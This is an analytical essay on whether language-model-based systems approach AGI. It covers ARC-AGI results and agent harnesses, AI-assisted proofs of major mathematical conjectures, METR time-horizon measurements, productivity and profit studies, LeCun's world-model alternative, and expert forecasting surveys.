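Teams in the annual competitions must run their systems offline on limited hardware, which rules out the largest models. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that every top team in 2024 adapted its system to each task while solving it, often by training briefly on the examples, and concludes that progress required more than scaling. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) named the "refinement loop" as the theme of 2025, when the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks was 24 percent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25 percent and that three other teams passed 85 percent.

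*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. It runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an LLM whose weights anyone can download, compressed to fit on four modest chips. Several copies of the model separately write and test programs, then another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, including reinforcement learning and faster software, rather than to any single component. The programs clearly help, but they don't account for all of the rise from 24 percent, because freely available models also improved enormously that year.

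### AlexNot, a solver without a neural network

Case and Danger took the opposite approach and left out neural networks entirely. Their program, AlexNot, looks for the rule that gives the shortest description of the examples. In outline, it tries to minimise

length of the program + length of the corrections its output needs

A program that lists every pixel needs no corrections but is very long. A program such as "Turn every shape upside down" is short, and if it leaves few errors, it is probably close to the real rule. AlexNot starts with simple programs, changes them at random, and keeps the programs that describe the examples best. Hand-written pattern detectors help select which changes to try, for example by detecting that the output looks like a mirrored input.

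AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Each task took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger point out that the score is comparable to the top three in the 2025 competition, at less than one five-thousandth of the cost. According to ARC Prize's results, the third-placed team scored 12.64 percent. The comparison is only approximate because those teams were tested on private tasks.

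Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the Kaggle leaderboard. The fairer comparison is probably with NVARC's 27.64 percent on the previous year's public leaderboard, which gives a gain of about 4 points. Compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.03 percent, the gain is 7.5 points. Even 4 points is worthwhile for a program that adds almost no computation, and the gain suggests that the two systems solve partly different tasks.

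The result looks much smaller beside frontier models' scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, seven times AlexNot's score and three times the pair's. According to Faisal, even a 76-million-parameter neural network trained from scratch reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. But frontier models cost vastly more to train and run, and nobody can read their reasoning the way one can read AlexNot's programs. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Their experiment is good evidence that explicit search can find new rules cheaply, but it does little to show that LLMs need explicit search to do so.

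### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a few available actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. The scoring squares the ratio between the two, so a player who needs ten times as many actions gets 1 percent of the credit for that level.

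Frontier models did very poorly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The models often noticed an action's local effects but misunderstood the game as a whole, or mistook it for a familiar one. Marcus and Chollet would expect this from systems that match patterns instead of building explicit models.

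In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 98.98 percent on the public games, though the researchers reran games with low scores using the stronger model and kept the better score. Tycho, a similar system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, reached 100 percent. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent with an agent system that manages the model's context, tools and memory.

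These scores show that the whole package works, but not which part is responsible. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested the parts by adding them one at a time. One version of the agent only had to describe the game's rules in words. The next also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, another had to keep simplifying that program, and the full version had to check that the program reproduced every recorded screen exactly. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games.

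| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | With a program | With simplification | With exact checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The full version always scored highest, beating the words-only version by 2 to 13 points, but it used about two to three times as many tokens. GPT-5.5 did worse when it had to write a program without the checker, perhaps because writing the simulator took effort away from playing. The choice of model mattered more, with the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort raising the words-only score by 32 points.

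With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the words-only version completed every level and scored 96.0, compared with 98.8 for the full version. Rodionov ran each game only once per setting, and Sol may have seen these public games in training. All the versions could write and run short programs at any time, so the experiment measures the value of requiring an agent to keep a checked program, not of code itself.

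Memory also made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's standard test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and a few notes. The software eventually dropped the oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts such settings in official tests if they were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all customers.

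GPT-6 Astra gained even more from the change. On games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, it scored at most 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one test where it kept its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels. Faisal reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 percent in the same two setups. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard software, 81.2 percent.

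The extra software that made this difference only lets the model keep and condense its own thoughts. It contains no rules about games, simulator or checker. So by late 2026, frontier models could do without the elaborate systems that weaker models had needed a few months earlier, as one would expect from Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal. The results are still strong evidence against the view that an LLM can't work out unfamiliar rules from a little experience.

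### Whether an LLM that uses tools is a hybrid

Marcus, by contrast, argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that the industry has quietly adopted the combination of neural networks and symbolic systems that he recommended for decades. When an LLM fails at a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle but writes a Python program that solves it, a symbolic system does the part that the network can't do reliably. He also cites Grok 4's improvement with tools. xAI reported that the model scored 25.4 percent without tools and 38.6 percent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tools included web search as well as code, so not all of that gain is due to symbolic computation.

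Those who favour general learning methods can reply that nobody built knowledge of the puzzle into Python, and that an interpreter that runs any program contains none of the built-in problem-solving ideas Sutton objects to. The LLM learned from text and reinforcement learning when a program would help, what to write and how to correct it. On this view, an accountant who uses a spreadsheet still does the accounting, and the spreadsheet is no evidence that accountants need a different kind of brain.

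Marcus is right on the plain meaning of the word. An LLM with a program interpreter has a distinct symbolic component, which makes the system much better at long exact calculations. He was also right that exact symbol manipulation would remain useful, contrary to people who expected ever-larger text predictors to need nothing else. He was less clearly right about the rest of his 2020 programme. He wanted systems that start with rich knowledge and explicit models of the world, but the most capable systems of 2026 mostly acquire both by training.

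Hybrid systems vary in how much knowledge people build into them. AlphaGeometry 2 relies on rules of geometric deduction that its designers wrote. AlphaProof learned its strategy but drew on Lean's mathematical library, a large collection of definitions and theorems that volunteers wrote by hand, so it contains "hard knowledge" in something like Krishna's sense. A coding assistant with Python has only a general tool. There is strong evidence that exact checking helps all of these systems, but the evidence that people must supply the knowledge comes mainly from narrow fields and weaker models.

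Astra's behaviour makes the line harder to draw, because it used explicit symbols but had no separate mechanism to apply them without error. In its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, it invented a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves, which ARC Prize compares to algebra. A short string might mean that one arm should extend to length three before another retracts. No interpreter ran these notes, so they affected play only through the network, yet Astra still played more efficiently than most people.

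In judging Krishna's estimate, what these systems are called matters less than when they appeared. ChatGPT could write and run Python in 2023, and AlphaProof followed in 2024, so both were known technologies when he spoke. If such combinations turn out to be enough for AGI, his claim is wrong on the wide reading, and Marcus can fairly credit hybrid systems. To defend 0 to 1 percent, Krishna would need a reason to think that LLMs with interpreters and proof checkers will still fall short of AGI, and the experiments with these systems don't provide one.

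## What systems built on language models have done by late 2026

In the second half of 2026, LLMs working with people, tools and proof checkers solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and in one case for 167 years. Nobody repeated these projects with one component removed, so outsiders can only infer what each component contributed from what the people involved have disclosed.

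### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the most famous of these problems in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every *s* that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spaced. If the conjecture is true, the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, must lie within about 1.1 million of what a standard formula predicts.

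On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was about 17.5 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and that it proved the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several independently written proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, which guards against a flaw in Lean itself. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

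Alpöge's account of the discovery, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, begins with an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had dealt with a related problem in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. To count the solutions of an equation, he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if each zero occurs *m* times,

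number of solutions ≤ d / m

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. The usual way to find repeated zeros is to differentiate, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the primes. They looked to theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another, for a substitute for repeated zeros. Claude suggested linking √X of these lifts in a chain to handle the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction and Claude supplied much of the technical mathematics. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His published timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a result from OpenAI's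 model, so the project also drew on another company's AI.

The proof bears on Krishna's remark that nobody knows how to infuse knowledge into models. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That is "hard knowledge", and Claude used it correctly in combinations that nobody had published. The experiments on two-step questions had left doubt about whether models could connect facts that no one had connected for them. Claude did so here, although Alpöge had told it roughly where to look.

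People don't yet understand the whole proof. On 25 November, Anthropic used Claude to produce an edition of about 478,000 lines (Dehaye, *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, 2026). Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. By contrast, human experts have worked through an earlier proof by OpenAI's model of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. One expert called the proof's implications "staggering", as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

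### How much the mathematicians contributed

Gary Marcus thinks current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but credits months of guidance by an exceptional mathematician, and argues that real AGI would not have needed the mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* similarly distinguishes this proof, which seems to have required its human expert, from other recent AI results.

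An earlier attempt seems to support Marcus, though it differed from the later one in more than one way. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though it improved a bound in a related problem from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Howlett covered that attempt at the time in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Claude succeeded in November with Alpöge's guidance, but by then they also had OpenAI's October results to build on and may have had a stronger model, so we can't tell from the two attempts which difference mattered.

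Other results needed much less human help. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of proofs from an internal model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took about three hours of computation, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI can't have used the swarms of 10,000 agents it had used before.

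By these figures, the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it attempted, which is remarkably high for open problems in mathematics. The failures do little harm because others can check a proof, but the same success rate would be useless in a job where nobody could tell the good answers from the bad ones. Forty-two percent of the results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen within days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

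The best evidence against a decisive role for human guidance came three days after the Riemann proof. It concerns VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about which polynomials a computer can calculate efficiently using only arithmetic. The determinant and the permanent, which each reduce a square grid of numbers to a single number, illustrate the conjecture. Both use every product that can be formed by multiplying one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. A 20 by 20 grid has about 2.4 × 10^18 products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant's conjecture implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

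Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture within hours of each other. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof and wrote the paper and 73,000 lines of Lean, while the company's researchers helped with the presentation. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the work went far beyond earlier techniques, according to the Chinese science newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Marcus had written his essay a day or two earlier, and his argument from human guidance does not apply to this result.

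Google DeepMind's result of 2 December again relied on an expert. It concerns class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation fails in an extended system of numbers. For example, adding √−5 to the whole numbers lets 6 factor as both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. Radar Digital (2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that a team of AI agents proved one case under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

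| Result | Model | What people did | Computer checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | Internal OpenAI model | Mostly gave one prompt to one agent | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | An expert guided the work for months | Complete Lean proof |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | Internal version of Claude | Helped with the presentation | Complete Lean proof |
| A case of Cohen–Lenstra | Internal version of Gemini 4, as a team of agents | An expert guided the work | Main theorems |

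The table leaves out how the companies trained these models. OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, and every leading laboratory used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed to the results.

### What the proof checker and its library contributed

Marcus also argues that mathematics has Lean and Mathlib, and he doubts that methods built around them will work in medicine, business or robotics. The later results don't address this argument. The Riemann proof builds directly on Mathlib, which has more than two million lines that people wrote over many years. But the original proof was about eight times as long as Mathlib, so most of its formal mathematics was new code, written with Claude.

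A Lean check also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof matches the argument Lean checked. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, for instance by producing infinite speeds from a smooth start. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, OpenAI formulated the result fully in Lean. But Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the Lean proof with OpenAI's written one and found that they did not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but readers can't assume that the written proof explains why it is true.

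Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to doubts like Marcus's. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That would include programming, chip design and much of AI research, but not the jobs Marcus has in mind. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers a world in which models solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. All three descriptions are consistent with the evidence. They differ mainly in how much human work they assume can be tested easily, which the proofs don't show.

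These results matter little under the narrow reading of Krishna's estimate, because no bare text predictor produced them. They matter a lot under the middle reading, because every system combined an LLM with more training and tools, much as laboratories were already doing in 2025. But the companies trained these models after Krishna spoke and haven't published their designs, so the models could contain an invention from 2026. Such an invention would hardly matter under his looser standard, by which Watson and today's LLMs are "the same technologies".

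### A broken signature scheme and faster biology software

Some of the year's achievements did not rely mainly on a proof checker. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years. The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack effectively halves the strength of the key. For a 128-bit key, that would cut the work of breaking it from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

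Cryptographers can check such an attack without Lean by working through the mathematics and running it on small keys. The HAWK result therefore extends the record from proofs to another field with reliable tests, but not to fields without them. The researcher's contribution is also unclear, because nobody measured how far the same person would have got in 60 hours with an older model, or how far the model would have got alone.

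In a similar case from biology, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal version of Claude took just under four weeks to make more than 30 openly available programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times faster on average. This saves biologists money and lets them work with larger molecules. But the task was to make software faster, and a program can measure speed exactly. Finding out whether a designed protein works in the body takes months of laboratory work, and reinforcement learning can't easily use a reward that arrives so slowly.

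### How long a task a model can finish

The evaluation organisation METR measures extended work by how long the same task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and had models attempt the same ones. For each model they fitted a curve, which in simplified form is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

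Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person ten hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. The range is wide because the test contained few tasks the model couldn't do. By the end of the year, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a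 day or more.

A model's time horizon at 50 percent success is a poor measure of how well it can do work that has to be right. In 2025, METR found that horizons at 80 percent success were only about a fifth as long. If that ratio holds and the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds 80 percent of the time on two-hour tasks, but reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about three minutes. The last figure is unreliable, since a few badly designed test tasks would be enough to distort it. Still, the drop in task length at higher success rates helps explain why models can complete impressive projects but remain hard to trust with routine ones.

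Models can work much longer when something catches their mistakes. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude spent 11 days translating the known proof into Lean, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. With a 99.9 percent chance of getting each one right and no checking by Lean, Claude would have had about a one in seven trillion chance of getting them all right. Lean also served as the project's memory, since later steps could use a proved theorem without Claude having to remember its proof. Few office jobs leave such a complete and reliable record.

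*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good research experiments, which is a different ability from carrying them out. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them. Keeping the agent fixed separates research judgement from programming skill, which the mathematical results can't do. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is strong evidence that LLMs can do more than carry out other people's plans, at least where experiments are quick and produce numerical results.

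### Memory and learning on the job

The tests in *A Definition of AGI* cover abilities that these projects didn't need. Hendrycks and colleagues scored each of the ten abilities they tested out of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
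| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. These scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026, which would surely do better at reasoning, given their results on ARC-AGI. The memory score is harder to raise by the same means. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and retrieval as workarounds for missing memory, so a model that relied only on those for memory would score 90 even with full marks in everything else.

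One can object that the result is what counts, and that a model with good notes behaves as though it remembered. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this, since it mastered unfamiliar games once the software let it keep its own reasoning. But those games last a few hundred moves, while a new employee spends months learning which customers exaggerate and which colleague to ask about invoices, and much of this never gets written down. Methods for storing such learning in a model's weights are still limited to small experiments, so the gap that worried Tworek remains.

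### Reliability and profits

Language models have performed less well in controlled trials of ordinary work than in the showpiece results. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

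The models in that trial are long out of date, and when METR repeated it with newer ones, the programmers seemed to be faster with AI. METR had trouble measuring the difference, because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Still, if experts can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work by almost 40 percentage points, one should be wary of anyone's estimate, including Alpöge's, of how much Claude or a mathematician contributed to a proof.

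Companies also report modest effects. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before. This fits Krishna's view of LLMs as useful but limited, though profits are a poor measure of what a model can do. If all the firms in a market adopt the same tool, they may have to pass the savings on to customers to stay competitive. Firms also take years to reorganise around a new technology, and a survey in August could hardly reflect models released that summer. Under OpenAI's work-based definition, the flat figure is a reason to think that AGI hadn't arrived by August 2026, but it is much weaker evidence that present methods can't achieve it.

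### Robots, cars and LeCun's alternative

In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, who studies machine learning at New York University, said that AI had already passed a common-sense notion of AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who also teaches there, answered by pointing to robots and self-driving cars. He has long argued that no machine learns to drive as easily as a teenager, who needs about 20 hours of practice, or to clear a dinner table as easily as a child, who needs no special training.

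The two men disagree partly about definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues give no points for handling objects, so an AI could score 100 without being able to load a dishwasher. If AGI has to do most of the work in the economy, physical skill matters a great deal. LeCun's examples also concern how quickly a machine learns, which is what Chollet's definition measures. By 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities, but they had needed far more practice than a teenager does to learn to drive.

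LeCun's explanation is that text is the wrong thing to learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, that comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

This is about as much data as the text used to train the largest LLMs, assuming 30 trillion tokens of three or four bytes each. The comparison is rough because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is compact. LeCun sees that repetition as an advantage because it gives a learner many chances to discover how objects behave.

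He wants machines to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that no one could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun therefore proposed a design called JEPA, which predicts only a summary of the next scene. One network, E, turns each scene into a list of numbers, and another, P, predicts the next list from the present one and an action. Training reduces the difference

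| P(E(present scene), action) − E(next scene) |

The model could reduce the difference to zero without learning anything if E gave every scene the same list of numbers, so each version of JEPA needs an extra rule to prevent this. To plan, the system tries many sequences of actions in its predictor, chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal, takes the first action in it and then plans again.

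The main published test is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from Meta. The researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. The model could then control arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, and in 65 to 80 percent of attempts it picked up an object and put it somewhere else. The small amount of robot data it needed supports LeCun's argument, but the task was simple, and people had to supply images of the intermediate goals. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in 2026 to develop world models.

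Robots built on language models have also advanced. In *π0.5* (2025), the start-up Physical Intelligence described a robot that uses a model trained on text and images and adapted to produce movements. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it still made mistakes. More than 97 percent of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including web data and other kinds of robot. So knowledge learned from language and pictures seems to transfer to physical tasks to some extent. Nobody has compared the two approaches with equal data, computing power and robots, and the published demonstrations are too different to show which approach is better.

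LeCun agrees with Krishna that LLMs alone will not reach AGI, but his alternative is closer to Sutton's than to Krishna's. He wants machines to discover how the world works by observing it, without engineers supplying what people already know. His proposed architecture, JEPA, was public three years before the Decoder interview, so it was already a known technology. If world models of this kind turn out to be what was missing, Krishna will have been right about LLMs but wrong to doubt that known technologies could lead to AGI.

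## Surveys, forecasts and how to judge a probability of one percent

Estimating the probability of AGI requires someone to weigh the evidence, because no theorem or test score yields a probability by itself. Since 2025, several organisations have asked large groups of experts to make that judgement. Some of those experts' forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### The AAAI survey

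The AAAI's survey of researchers, conducted for a study of the field's future, comes closest to a poll on Krishna's claim. Of the 475 respondents in AAAI (2025), 67 percent worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. About 20 percent were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

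The 76 percent is a share of respondents, not a probability. "Unlikely" might mean 30 percent to one respondent and 2 percent to another. If the doubters meant 20 percent on average and everyone else meant 60 percent, the group average would be about 30 percent. Even if every doubter meant 1 percent and everyone else meant 50 percent, the group average would be about 13 percent.

The answers also don't settle the middle reading of Krishna's estimate. "Current approaches" covers more than LLMs, but "scaling up" suggests making them larger without changing them much. A researcher who expected reinforcement learning, tools and better memory to lead to AGI could reasonably have answered "unlikely". In addition, the AAAI did the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new.

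Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent is probably a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

The survey gives more direct support to Krishna's interest in hybrid systems. Of those who answered about reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But "half" is hard to interpret for an LLM that calls a proof checker, since the checker might do most of the verifying without inventing any of the proof.

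### When experts expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer survey in which respondents give probabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, and members of the public.

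The panel's eighth set of questions, from April and May 2026, covered AGI. Under the definition in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is close to OpenAI's work-based definition but excludes manual jobs.

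The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by a given year is the chance under that assumption multiplied by 80 percent. The result is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

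| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median year of 2047.

The question counts AGI by any route, including routes nobody has thought of yet, so these figures are not estimates for known technologies. But someone who accepts both the 80 percent and Krishna's 1 percent for known technologies must believe that known technologies would account for only one in eighty of the cases in which AGI arrives.

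### How the panel's forecasts have fared

The panel also forecast how METR's time horizons would grow, using the stricter standard of 80 percent success. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that experts had expected over about eight months had happened within three weeks.

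Experts gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. METR had measured the horizon doubling every four months since 2023. At that rate, it would grow from just over three hours to eight around November 2026. If it doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Both dates are extrapolations, but both are earlier than any of the three groups expected.

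A programming test produced a similar surprise. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so the score meant five correct answers. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other well-known tests.

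Such errors don't imply that the same people are wrong about AGI. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected AGI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted AI's progress in 2025 about equally well. This is partly because people can expect high test scores and still doubt that the tests measure what matters. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how much we can infer from benchmarks.

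### The forecast about mathematics

Some forecasters, however, explained their doubts by citing fundamental limits of LLMs, and those explanations can be checked. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven of these problems in 2000, and six were still open, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

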